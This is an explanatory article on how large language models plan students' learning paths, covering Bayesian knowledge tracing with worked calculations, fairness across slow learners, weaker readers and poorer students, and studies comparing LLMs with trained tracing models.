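# Reliability and fairness of learning paths planned by large language models

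## What a learning-path planner decides

A learning path is an ordered set of concepts, exercises or courses for one student with one goal, and a learning-path planner is the system that produces it. For most of the history of schooling, teachers planned the path using textbooks whose authors had already settled much of the order. Computer programs began to share this work in the 1970s. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have taken on more of it in study apps, tools for teachers and college advising. The term "planner" covers the whole system, whether an LLM chooses the path alone or with other software.

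Planning is different from tutoring, although one product often does both in the same chat window. A planner decides whether a student should study the dot product this week, while a tutor explains it.

### The four parts of a planner

Any planner needs a curriculum map, a learner state, a rule for choosing the next item, and an update after the student has worked. Some products implement these as separate pieces of software. In others, a single LLM handles all four, which makes them hard to tell apart.

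The curriculum map lists the items to learn and marks the prerequisites a student must master before attempting each one. It can be drawn as points joined by arrows, with each arrow marking a prerequisite. The arrows must not form a loop, because a student could not start any item in the loop without first mastering another item in it.

The learner state is the planner's current record or estimate of what the student has mastered, often a number between 0 and 1 for each item. Mastery means knowing an item well enough to move on, and in practice it is usually a threshold on that number. (Estimating the number from a student's answers over time goes by the name of knowledge tracing.)

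The choosing rule first narrows the map to the admissible next steps. An item is admissible if the student has not mastered it but has mastered all its prerequisites. If M[c] is the student's mastery of item c and τ is the threshold, then c is admissible when M[c] < τ and M[p] ≥ τ for every prerequisite p of c. Several items are usually admissible, so the rule then needs a basis for choosing one, and the natural basis is the student's goal.

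After the student has worked on the chosen item, the update revises the learner state and the rule runs again. *PersonaPath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing LLMs as planners, writes this cycle as Mₜ₊₁[u] ← Sim(Mₜ[u], D(aₜ)). Here aₜ is the concept the planner picks at step t, D(aₜ) is its difficulty, u is the curriculum unit that contains it, and Sim is a formula that simulates a student's learning. The path ends when mastery (M) of the target unit reaches the threshold τ. In a live product, a real student replaces Sim, and the system has to infer the new mastery value from what the student writes or clicks.

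An example from the same paper shows why the goal matters. Two students attempted the same three exercises, and both solved the one on vector coordinates but missed the ones on vector addition and the dot product. Student A wants to reach the equations of straight lines, while Student B wants to understand vectors. A system given only their right and wrong answers can give both the same path: vector decomposition, then component-wise addition, then the component-wise dot product. That sequence suits Student B, but Student A needs a path from what she has mastered to straight-line equations, which the system couldn't infer from her exercise record.

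Suppose the map has arrows from vector coordinates to vector decomposition and to the slope of a line, and another from slope to line equations. The two students share a map and a learner state, so decomposition and slope are admissible for both, but line equations are not yet. The students differ only in their goals, so the planner chooses decomposition for Student B and slope for Student A. If Student A does well on slope, the update raises her estimate above the threshold and line equations become admissible. If she does badly, the rule keeps her on slope. A planner with no update would move her on in either case.

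### Planning before language models

The oldest systematic version of learning-path planning is mastery learning, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom set out in 1968 and which needed no computer. A teacher divides a course into short units and tests the class at the end of each one. Students who score below a set mark, commonly 80 or 90 per cent, get corrective work and a second test before they go on. The map is a single line of units, and the learner state is a pass or a fail on each. Every student takes the same route, but the time and help they get vary.

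Intelligent tutoring systems, which researchers began to build in the 1970s, represent the student's state in much more detail. Their designers model a subject such as algebra as a set of separate skills. The program compares each step of a student's work with that model, keeps a running estimate of the student's mastery of each skill, and picks problems that exercise the weak ones. In the 1980s the mathematicians Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne formally described which items a student is ready to learn given what she already knows. The approach is precise but expensive, because experts must build a new model for each subject.

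Online exercise platforms such as ASSISTments and Junyi Academy accumulated large logs of who had tried which exercise and who got it right, which gave researchers a cheaper way to recommend the next exercise. As Liu and colleagues recount, some used collaborative filtering, a technique from online shopping, to match each student with others who had similar records. Others treated the path as a search problem and used genetic algorithms, which combine good orderings to produce better ones. More recent work uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to pick the sequence that leads to the highest later performance. A few of these systems take a goal as input, but most infer the next step from exercise records alone and would recommend the same step to Students A and B.

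LLMs can do three things that earlier systems mostly could not. They can read free text, so a student can type that she has a test on line equations on Friday and never understood slope. They can explain the order of a path in plain language, and they can propose a path in a subject for which nobody has built a model. Ng and Fung (2024), in *Educational Personalized Learning Path Planning with Large Language Models*, did all this with little more than prompts. One prompt asked the model to assess a learner's understanding of a topic and suggest the next three concepts, a second asked which areas the learner found hard, and a third asked why one concept should come before another. With these prompts, the accuracy of GPT-4's paths rose from 75.8 to 88.3 per cent. That figure deserves little weight, because Ng and Fung define accuracy only as the correctness of the recommended path and do not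 report how many learners took part. The paper is more useful for showing that a paragraph of instructions could now produce a planner that once took a team of subject experts to build.

Commercial products took the same approach. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in 2025, the feature ran on custom instructions to the general model, and the company accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback. Such inconsistency matters more for a plan than for an explanation, because two different explanations of slope may both be good, but a student who gets a different order of topics each time she opens the app does not really have a path to follow.

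### From the next exercise to the choice of course

Planners make decisions at very different scales. The smallest decision is which exercise a student should do next. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, scanned ten American curriculum and technology providers. Its report, *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), gives the example of a practice engine that predicts which skill a student is weak in and adjusts the difficulty of problems in real time. Such a system may make dozens of these small choices in an afternoon.

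Planning a sequence for a term, or for the weeks before an exam, is a larger commitment than choosing the next exercise. It determines which topics get time and which are left out, and the student may not discover a gap until the exam. Choosing a course or track is a larger commitment still, such as whether a ninth-grader takes algebra or which modules a college student needs for a nursing degree. These choices come up once or twice a year and affect which options are open later. A planner may do well at one scale and poorly at another. It can pick a suitable next exercise without knowing any degree requirements, or produce a degree plan that meets all of them for a student who cannot yet do fractions.

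### Why a wrong plan can do more harm than a wrong answer

Suppose a planner gives Student A the path meant for Student B. The exercises are sound, the explanations are correct, and her marks improve. If the chatbot had given her a wrong formula, she could have checked it against a textbook or run into a contradiction in the next problem. But her plan's error is that it leaves out material she needs, and she may not find out until she is tested on line equations.

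An estimate that is too low can also perpetuate itself, because a planner that withholds an item collects no answers on it that could correct the estimate. With single exercises, the error tends to correct itself within a session or two, because a student who starts too low gets everything right and her estimate rises. With whole courses, the planner gets no such correction, because a student produces no results in a course she never took.

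Schools sorted students by their weaknesses long before they had software. In *The future of personalized learning cannot be built on technology alone*, Rabanera (2026), a high-school algebra teacher, describes students who arrive already labelled "remedial" or "low-performing", and he fears that AI will sort students by what they cannot do yet. He would start from what a student cares about. One of his students, who cared about cars, music and making money, learned algebra through car loans and monthly payments. This is one teacher's experience, but it bears on the design of the rule for choosing what to teach next, because a planner that has a list of gaps and no goal can only fill gaps.

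Whether anyone notices a bad plan depends a good deal on who sees it first. EdReports distinguishes teacher-facing tools, where the teacher should remain the last check on what reaches students, from student-facing tools, which remove that check. Even an attentive teacher sees one plan at a time, and some faults show up only when a plan is compared with other students' plans. Students and their parents ordinarily won't have those other plans either.

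### Where planners are in use in 2026

Google's study notebooks come close to a complete planner for the general public, because they have a goal, a learner state, a choice and an update. *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026) describes how a student types a goal or uploads class materials and takes a diagnostic quiz, after which Gemini builds a plan of short lessons and revises it as further quiz results come in. *Here's how to make study notebooks in the Gemini app* (Lanquist, 2026) adds that a dashboard helps the student see what to prioritise next. Kirtikar and Walport mention no separate map of prerequisites, so the order of the lessons presumably depends on the uploaded materials and the model's general knowledge. Google released the notebooks to adults' personal accounts in June 2026 and announced that school accounts,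 including those of students under 18, would follow within weeks. Teachers will be able to assign a notebook to a class, and eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* reports that students cannot add or edit the sources in an assigned notebook. This restriction keeps the plan close to the course but also prevents students from bringing in a topic the notebook lacks.

Guided Learning, a lighter feature of the same app, can lay out a study plan for a topic before teaching each step. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* gives the example of Spanish verb conjugations.

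Other large platforms also plan learning paths, but it is harder to tell what part an LLM plays. Khan Academy, a nonprofit with a free library of lessons and exercises, claims 1.3 million students for its classroom platform and advertises "learning journeys" that show teachers what each student needs next. Stellic (2026) says its software for planning college degrees reaches more than a million students. Neither figure measures how many students had their path chosen by an LLM.

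Most reported uses of AI in college advising do not involve choosing courses. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas is introducing a platform to about 46,000 students that pools data from across the college and directs students to tutoring, advising or financial aid. *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (BYU-Idaho, 2026) describes an adviser at Brigham Young University–Idaho who uses AI in her meetings selectively, with the student's permission, to spend less time looking things up.

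*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) provides the best adoption figures for American schools, from a survey of 1,254 principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety per cent reported that teachers in their school were using generative AI by June 2025, up from 6 per cent three years earlier. Little of this use was planning for individual students. Seventy-six per cent of schools had no licence or contract for AI tutoring, and 88 per cent of principals said AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching. By the principals' estimates, teachers used AI mainly for administrative tasks and lesson planning, and about a quarter of students used it for personalised tutoring or explanations. These estimates are guesses, because principals do not sit with students as they work, and they miss planning done at home or inside products that a school does not think of as AI.

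That last group may be large. Almost none of the providers in the EdReports scan stated what type of AI a product used unless it was generative. In *Study*, a news article on the scan, Apfel quotes a Pennsylvania principal who found that tools his school already used had built-in AI that nobody had told him about. LLM planners in schools therefore cannot be counted yet. It seems safe to conclude that LLMs are common in schools, but that few schools so far knowingly use them to choose individual students' paths.

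Schools have adopted AI unevenly. Campos and Singleton combined policies, training, tutoring tools and other measures into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. The index was 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of the spread of scores) lower for each SD increase in the disadvantage of a school's students. This gap is modest, and district size accounted for about a third of it. Campos and Singleton argue that the inequality that matters is in schools' capacity to guide and supervise AI, rather than in access to it. Gonzalez, who teaches English learners in a low-income school near Chicago, reports in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* that many schools like hers are still trying to get access.

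### Two meanings of fairness

People who call a planner fair may mean either of two things. One is that similar students get similar plans. Stated mathematically, the difference between two students' plans should be no greater than some fixed multiple of the difference between the students. Applying this rule requires deciding which differences between students count. A student's name should not count, but goals must, because otherwise the rule would require the same path for Students A and B.

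*More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) describes a test of this first kind, which Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for families, ran on AI assistants for teachers. The testers gave the assistants hypothetical students whose names suggested they were white or Black. Each response looked innocuous by itself, but across many responses, white-sounding female names drew more supportive ones and Black-sounding names drew shorter, less helpful ones. The test covered advice to teachers rather than learning paths, but a planner that receives a student's name along with her quiz results could show the same bias.

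The other meaning is that plans serve groups equally well. For example, students from poorer families or those still learning the language of instruction get plans as accurate and useful as everyone else's. Checking this requires measuring how good the plans are, such as by the share of students who reach their goal, and comparing the results between groups.

A planner can be fair in one sense but not the other. Suppose Student C has the same goal and exercise record as Student B, but missed the two vector questions because she could not follow the English. The planner gives them the same plan, which looks fair in the first sense, but Student C spends two weeks on material she already knows. If this happens to most students who are new to English, the planner is unfair in the second sense. Fixing this means treating Student C differently from Student B, perhaps by giving her a diagnostic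 quiz in her first language. Conversely, a planner might steer students with certain names towards easier work in algebra and harder work in geometry, and the group averages could still be equal.

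## Estimating what the student already knows

Student C's bad plan began with a wrong learner state. She could not follow two questions in English, and the planner took this as evidence that she did not know vectors. A planner cannot observe knowledge directly and has to infer it from a student's answers or words.

### Where the estimate comes from

The most direct method is a diagnostic test before the path begins, like the quiz that opens a Google study notebook. It needs no record of past work, and a teacher can see which answers led to which conclusion. But three questions on each of 40 items would make a test of 120 questions, so designers ask fewer and infer the rest from the map of prerequisites. For example, a student who can find the slope of a line presumably understands coordinates. The result also goes out of date as soon as the student starts learning.

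Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from the answers they give while practising, so it needs no separate test. The older form, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), updates the estimate for each skill with a short formula. Deep knowledge tracing replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the answer records of thousands of earlier students. Both forms need someone to collect those records and label every exercise with a skill, so they are of little use for a new course.

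An LLM can skip that stage and estimate what the student has mastered from a prompt containing her log or the transcript of a conversation with her, as with Ng and Fung's first prompt. The model can use the wording of a question and the student's working, which most tracing models ignore. For example, a student's comment that she added the lengths of two vectors and forgot their directions reveals more than a wrong answer alone.

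Systems that combine an LLM with a knowledge-tracing model usually use the tracing model to update the estimate of what the student knows, and the LLM to read text, describe the student or choose the next exercise.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced BKT in 1994. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, describe it as still the most used tracing model in working tutoring systems, although deep models predict answers better. BKT treats a skill as something a student either knows or does not know, and it keeps one number, L, for the probability that she knows it. Four parameters govern L:

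- initial mastery, the value of L before any practice
- the learning rate T, the chance that a student who does not know the skill learns it from one exercise
- the slip rate S, the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly
- the guess rate G, the chance that a student who does not know it answers correctly

Designers normally estimate these from earlier students' answers, once for each skill, so every student gets the same four values. After each answer the program first works out P, the probability that the student already knew the skill:

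- after a right answer, P = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- after a wrong answer, P = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that she learned from the exercise itself: new L = P + (1 − P)T.

If a student's initial mastery is 0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2, a right answer could mean that she knows the skill and did not slip (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) or that she does not know it and guessed (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The first case makes up 0.27 of the total 0.41, so P, the probability that she knew the skill when she answered, is 0.66. Adding the chance that she has just learned it, 0.34 × 0.1, raises L, the mastery estimate, to 0.69. A second right answer raises L to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) gives 0.95 as the typical threshold, so the planner now moves her on. If she had got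 the first question wrong, L would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.15.

### When the parameters do not fit the student

The 0.98 is only as accurate as the four parameters used to calculate it. If the true guess rate is 0.2, a student who has not learned the skill will guess three answers in a row correctly 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the true rate is 0.4, perhaps because the questions have only two or three options or the app gives generous hints, the figure rises to 6.4 per cent.

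A student who is guessing also gets more than one chance, because with these parameters any run of three right answers lifts the estimate past 0.95, however many wrong answers came before it. Over ten questions, the chance of guessing at least one such run is about 5 per cent at a guess rate of 0.2 and 31 per cent at 0.4. If the model had used the correct guess rate of 0.4, its estimate would have reached only 0.89 after three right answers at the start, and the planner would have set a fourth question.

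A wrong learning rate causes errors in a different way. Suppose the model uses a rate of 0.1, but a student's actual rate is 0.02. She misses two questions and then gets three right.

| | Start | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the model's learning rate (0.1) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Estimate with her own learning rate (0.02) | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

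The planner passes her after the fifth answer. With her own learning rate, the probability that she has the skill is 0.78, so more than a fifth of students like her would move on without it. The error mainly affects students who start with mistakes. If she had answered the first three questions correctly, the two estimates would have agreed to within one percentage point, because neither would have depended much on learning during practice.

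### Faster and slower learners

In 1994, Corbett and Anderson found in their own data that their model overestimated below-average students and underestimated above-average ones. The below-average students got more practice than their classmates, but still less than they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill treated this pattern as a question of equity and measured it with simulated students, so they knew exactly who had learned the skill.

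Half of the simulated students learned at a rate of 0.05 per exercise and half at 0.3. A single BKT model fitted to all of them estimated the rate at 0.096. When that model was used to judge mastery, 5.5 per cent of slow learners moved on without the skill, compared with 0.3 per cent of fast learners, and both groups did about five more exercises than they needed. If every student got the same amount of practice, getting the gap that small would take an average of about 46 surplus exercises per student. A cruder rule that the ASSISTments platform has used, three right answers in a row, passed 10.3 per cent of slow learners and 0.9 per cent of fast learners too early.

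Because skills build on each other, a gap of five percentage points on one skill can widen over a sequence. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of slow learners would miss at least one skill in a chain of five, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of fast learners.

Using a separate model for each kind of learner nearly solved the problem in this simulation, with 3 per cent of slow learners and 2 per cent of fast ones passing too early. But this remedy depends on BKT's assumption that students learn a skill all at once. Doroudi and Brunskill ran a second simulation in which students improved gradually, following the additive factor model. In that model, the probability of a right answer at the i-th exercise is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β + γi))), where θ is the student's ability, β the difficulty of the skill and γ the student's learning rate. When BKT classed the skill as mastered, slow learners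 had, on average, a 49 per cent chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners 60 per cent. Using separate models still left a gap of 11 points.

Tracing with the additive factor model brought both groups to about 96 per cent. It re-estimated each student's ability and learning rate as she worked. The test favoured this model because its equation had generated the answers. The model also left almost nobody behind among the students who learned all at once, but it gave slow learners about 19 unnecessary exercises each and fast learners about 10.

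Whether that trade is good depends on what a school counts as equitable. Doroudi and Brunskill ask only that slow and fast learners end up knowing the same amount, even if slow learners take longer. But when the number of lessons is fixed, the extra exercises keep slow learners from reaching some topics. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, cite an experiment by Prihar and others in which a lower mastery threshold produced significantly more learning because students got to more of the material. Raising the threshold for everyone is therefore a doubtful remedy, even though it reduces the number of students who pass too early.

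### Unequal errors among real students

Schools do not record who learns slowly, so studies of real students compare groups that schools do record or that researchers can infer. Zambrano and colleagues report the most reassuring result, from 5,856 students in 12 American schools who used MATHia, a maths tutoring program from Carnegie Learning. BKT predicted answers about equally well for every group, including 1,296 English learners and 838 students with special needs, and for combinations of groups. But MATHia is a favourable case, because it has used BKT for more than two decades and its designers have modified exercises that the model predicted badly.

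Stinar and colleagues instead divided 8,549 MATHia students by reading ability, which another model estimated from their first few interactions with the program. They classed the lowest quarter as emerging readers, a group that may include both students new to English and native speakers who struggle to read. The overall size of BKT's errors was the same for both groups, but the direction differed. In 2021–22, BKT predicted that emerging readers would get 70.8 per cent of first attempts right, and they got 68.7 per cent. It predicted 75.2 per cent for the other students, who got 77.6 per cent. BKT therefore slightly overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated everyone else, which is the pattern Corbett and Anderson described. The next year's errors were in the same directions but smaller.

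Some individual skills had much larger gaps. For applying exponents, the model's predictions were 26 percentage points lower for emerging readers than for other students. Stinar and colleagues count 36 of 50 skills as biased against weaker readers on this measure. However, the measure includes any difference in predictions, even one that matches how students really performed, so the count does not show that the model misjudged weaker readers on 36 skills.

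*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four deep tracing models on two public datasets. Its basic measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On 15.9 million answers from Eedi, an online maths platform, every model's AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower for students eligible for free school meals, a common British indicator of poverty, than for other students. The gap is small but too consistent to be chance. The most accurate model had the largest gap. When the researchers removed the component that stored a difficulty value for each exercise, both the extra accuracy and the extra unfairness disappeared.

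Gender made almost no difference on Eedi, but on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, the models predicted women's results less well than men's. This gap appeared when the pass mark, which defined a correct answer, was 40 or 70, but not when it was 60.

Standard technical fixes did little in either study. Stinar and colleagues reweighted the training data to balance the groups, and the BKT results barely changed. Dang and colleagues tried reweighting and also trained models to keep a second network from identifying a student's group. Neither method reduced the gap, except in one run that ruined the model's accuracy. Dang and colleagues cite Barrett and others, who had more success by adding time to BKT, which changed how it models learning.

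### Language, disability and short records

None of these tracing models takes a student's background as an input, but background affects the answers they use. A student who knows vectors but reads English slowly has a high slip rate on word problems, in BKT's terms. At the model's slip rate of 0.1, a student who knows the skill gets three questions in a row right 73 per cent of the time. If reading difficulties raise her slip rate to 0.5, this falls to 12.5 per cent, and the program counts most of her mistakes as ignorance of vectors. A hand tremor that causes wrong clicks would have the same effect, as would a time limit for a student with dyslexia or a diagram that a screen reader cannot describe.

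The group comparisons cannot rule this out, because they test whether a model predicts answers. A model could correctly predict every time that Student C will miss her next English word problem and still be wrong about what she knows. The near-equal results that Zambrano and colleagues report for English learners and students with special needs are consistent with this kind of error. So is Dang and colleagues' finding of no significant gap for disabled students, which is also based on only 327 test students at a university, with about seven predictions each. Stinar and colleagues suggest modelling reading as a separate skill in exercises that require it, so that misunderstanding the question lowers the reading estimate instead of the maths one, but they did not test this.

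Short records also distort the estimate. A student who has just changed schools, or who shares a device with siblings, has few answers on file, so her estimate stays near the starting value, which is an average over other people. Each new answer can also change it sharply. In the worked example, one answer moves L from 0.30 to either 0.69 or 0.15. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the planner is deciding where a new student should start. Lv, Liu and colleagues found in *GenAL* that existing programs for recommending paths did well on data with more than 90 records per student and badly on data with only 13, where some produced no improvement.

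### How a low estimate sustains itself

After two wrong answers, Student C's estimate for vectors is 0.12. She can no longer move on to topics that require vectors, and the planner may send her back to coordinates. She answers all the coordinates questions correctly, which raises her estimate for that skill to 0.98. But standard BKT updates each skill separately, so her estimate for vectors is still 0.12 at the end of the week. On the dashboard, she appears to be doing well at the right level.

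More success on the easy work will not get her out of it, because the planner has stopped testing her on vectors. If it tests them again with the same kind of English word problem, her real slip rate makes another low estimate likely. A deep tracing model can use answers on one skill to help estimate another, so good work on coordinates might raise its estimate for vectors a little. But it learned those links from data on other students, most of whom could read the questions.

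The same loop affects the data used to refit the model. When a company refits its model on last year's logs, the answers on harder items come mostly from students whom the old model allowed to attempt them. The records that would show the error are missing because students like Student C never got those items. A developer can therefore find excellent accuracy on advanced items in the logs and still learn nothing about the students who never saw them.

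An estimate that is too high, by contrast, tends to produce evidence of the error. The student moves on, struggles with the next item and loses time and perhaps confidence, but her wrong answers give the planner information it can use. A developer who looks only for complaints and failed exercises will find these cases but miss the students held back by estimates that were too low.

### Language models against trained tracing models

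Three recent studies used LLMs in place of a tracing model to predict from a student's earlier answers whether she would get the next question right. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared deep knowledge tracing with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training on student records). *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) tested several small commercial and open models. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (Karbasi, 2026) prompted OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini to reason about each student before giving a probability.

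| Study | Test data | Trained tracing models | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooshyar and colleagues | ASSISTments 2009–10, 724 students | AUC 0.83 | Llama 3 8B: AUC 0.69 as released, 0.77 fine-tuned |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | An online learning platform, 1,600 students | 71.8 to 72.8% correct | GPT-4o-mini 58.6%, Qwen2.5-7B 64.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, Llama 1B fine-tuned 71.0% |
| Karbasi | ASSISTments 2009, 2012 and 2017, 10 students each | Not run on the same students | o3: AUC 0.61; GPT-4.1-mini: AUC 0.63 and 0.64 |

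Students in the second study answered 66.5 per cent of questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a right answer would have matched Gemini's accuracy and beaten GPT-4o-mini's. In the first study, Llama 3 as released predicted only a fifth of the wrong answers, so a planner that relied on it would have classified nearly every student as ready.

Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether estimates rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. Estimates from Llama 3 as released moved the wrong way half the time. After fine-tuning, they did so 45 per cent of the time, with much larger swings. The trained tracing model did better, but its estimates still moved the wrong way 41 per cent of the time, which is a reason not to treat them as a clean measure of mastery either. The tracing model had the lowest error early in students' records, when a planner most needs help. Among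 students whose results fluctuated, it was wrong on 31 per cent of early answers, compared with 41 per cent for Llama 3 and 33 per cent for the fine-tuned version.

The comparisons are not entirely fair to the LLMs. Hooshyar and colleagues gave Llama 3 quiz numbers and skill names but left out the text of the questions, the main information an LLM could use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included the question text but allowed only a one-word answer. Most of them work for Eedi, and one of the tracing models in their comparison is their own. Karbasi supplied the text and let the models reason, and the scores were still low, with an AUC for one student of 0.16, far worse than guessing. But that test used only thirty students, chosen to balance right and wrong answers, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. However, Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which GPT-4 and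 GLM-4 matched deep tracing models at predicting the next answer when the prompt contained detailed text about the exercises.

All of these LLMs are also old or small by the standards of December 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do. General ability may not be the main obstacle, since fine-tuning brought a Llama model with only a billion parameters to within a percentage point of one of the trained tracing models, far ahead of larger LLMs without such training. The untrained models seem to lack exposure to how students' answers usually develop. A stronger LLM might make up for that by reasoning, but a buyer should ask for a test on student records before assuming so.

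Cost is a weaker reason than accuracy to prefer a tracing model over a large language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate that 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost under $2 a year with a tracing model and $2,322 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini costs more than 1,000 times as much, but only about two cents per student.

LLMs do offer an explanation that a teacher can read. In one of Karbasi's examples, o3 gave a student an 85 per cent chance of answering an integer division question correctly because she had answered two similar ones correctly, but went no higher because two answers are not many. This explanation is sensible and a teacher could argue with it, but, as Karbasi points out, it does not show how the model actually arrived at 85. A teacher also cannot assume that an LLM has used everything in its prompt. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which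 Borchers and Shou removed one piece of information at a time from 75 real tutoring situations and compared three LLMs' replies. The replies changed reliably only when the student's wrong steps were removed.

### Combining the two

Tracing models can't take conversation as input, so dialogue is the natural place to add an LLM. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* (Zhang, Guo and Li) used Llama 3 8B to convert middle-school students' chats with a maths chatbot into numbers, such as signs of confusion or evidence of mastery. Feeding these numbers directly into a deep tracing model lowered its average AUC from 0.599 to 0.592. The AUC rose to 0.609 when the researchers added a component that learned how much weight to give the conversation at each step. With a second tracing model, the AUC for the worst-served of ten groups of students rose from 0.483, which is below chance, to 0.567.

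Zhang and colleagues intended the method for students with short records. Their paper defines the ten groups in one place by how much students had practised and in another by how far through their work they were, so it is hard to tell who benefited. The scores are also low for any tracing model. A more useful result for builders is that extra information from an LLM made the estimate worse until its influence was controlled.

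In GenAL, by Lv and colleagues, a deep tracing model estimates the student's mastery of each goal, so the LLM does not have to calculate it. The LLM turns those estimates and the answer log into a written profile, which covers, for instance, whether the student does better on real-world or abstract questions. A second LLM component uses the profile to choose exercises. However, tracing models also produce the test scores in the evaluation, so the reported gains do not show that the estimated learner state was accurate for any real student.

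Text can also improve the skill labels that tracing depends on. Karbasi regrouped exercises by similarity of wording and retrained a deep tracing model on the new groups. Predictions improved on two ASSISTments datasets and got worse on a third, so a developer would have to test the new labels on each curriculum.

### Checks to run

The basic check is calibration. If the model gives a set of answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them should be right, and the same should hold at every other probability. Developers can check this with existing logs. They need to repeat the check for each group of students, because estimates that are too high for one group and too low for another can look perfect overall. They also need to repeat it for each skill, because averages hide the worst cases. On one Eedi topic, Dang and colleagues measured a gap between richer and poorer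 students that was more than five times the overall gap.

Gaps between small groups can be large by chance. To account for this, Dang and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random many times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap as big as the real one. They also recommend repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Missing labels limit what any audit can find. For example, 71 per cent of the Eedi students had no record of free-school-meal eligibility.

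Testers should check the mastery threshold separately, by giving students new questions a week or two after the planner has passed them. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, students who really have a 95 per cent chance of knowing a skill should get about 86 per cent of these questions right (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2). Suppose students new to English get 70 per cent. If the slip and guess rates are right for them, only about 71 per cent have learned the skill. But they would also get 70 per cent if all of them had learned it and reading difficulties had raised their slip rate to 0.3. To distinguish between these explanations, testers have to ask some of the questions in the students' first language or read them aloud.

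When an LLM estimates what a student knows, two quick tests come first. Running the same student's log through the model several times shows whether the estimate is stable. Adding a right answer to the end of the log in one run, and a wrong answer in another, shows whether the estimate moves in the right direction.

Nobody can tell from the logs alone which students the planner has wrongly held back, so the school or vendor has to test for them. It draws a random sample of students who have stayed below the threshold on an item for, say, two weeks, and gives each a few questions on that item in a form the student can read. If the model's estimate for these students is 0.12, it predicts that they will get about 28 per cent of the answers right. If they get 60 per cent right, more than half of them probably knew the material already. The sample has to be random because a teacher asked to nominate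 students will tend to choose those she already suspects the system has misjudged, and may miss others, such as Student C, who had a week of perfect scores on coordinates.

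## Choosing how the model produces the plan

Even with a good estimate of what Student A knows, someone still has to decide how the planner turns it into a path to line equations, and how much of that work to give to an LLM rather than other software. That decision affects the running cost and, more importantly, whether anyone can later find out why a student got a particular path.

### A single prompt

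The simplest planner is one LLM with a description of the student in its prompt. The LLM alone decides which topics the subject contains, which topics depend on others, what the student has yet to learn and what she should do next. No other software checks the result.

Ng and Fung's prompts are an early example, tested against plain prompts on GPT-4 and an older open model, Llama 2 70B. Llama's accuracy rose from 72.4 to 85.6 per cent, about as much as GPT-4's. Learners rated the recommendations in surveys, and GPT-4 also supplied qualitative evaluations, although it was one of the two models under test. In a three-month follow-up, learners' test scores improved by 18.7 per cent with the designed prompts on Llama and by 12.3 per cent with the plain ones. The paper does not explain which learners got which paths, so readers cannot tell whether the prompts caused the difference.

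A single prompt is still a sensible prototype, because a developer can change it in minutes. Adding mastery estimates should help, since Liu and colleagues found them to be an important input. But unless the prompt also lists the school's materials, the LLM may recommend a lesson that does not exist.

### Writing an exercise, then finding a real one

One remedy is to have the LLM write an exercise and then use a search program to find the closest real one. A tracing model first identifies the student's weak concepts. These go into a prompt with a target difficulty and a few sample exercises, and the LLM writes a new exercise to match. The search program converts that text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vector of every exercise in the bank. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two vectors point in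 the same direction. The student sees only the exercises from the bank with the highest scores, not the one the LLM wrote.

Every item on the path therefore exists, and a teacher can add an exercise to the bank without retraining anything. However, the search can retrieve an exercise that has almost the same wording as the LLM's but practises a different skill. For example, if the LLM writes "Find the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 6)" for Student A, the search might return an exercise that asks for the distance between those points. Checking the skill label of each retrieved exercise would catch this. The search also doesn't put the exercises in order.

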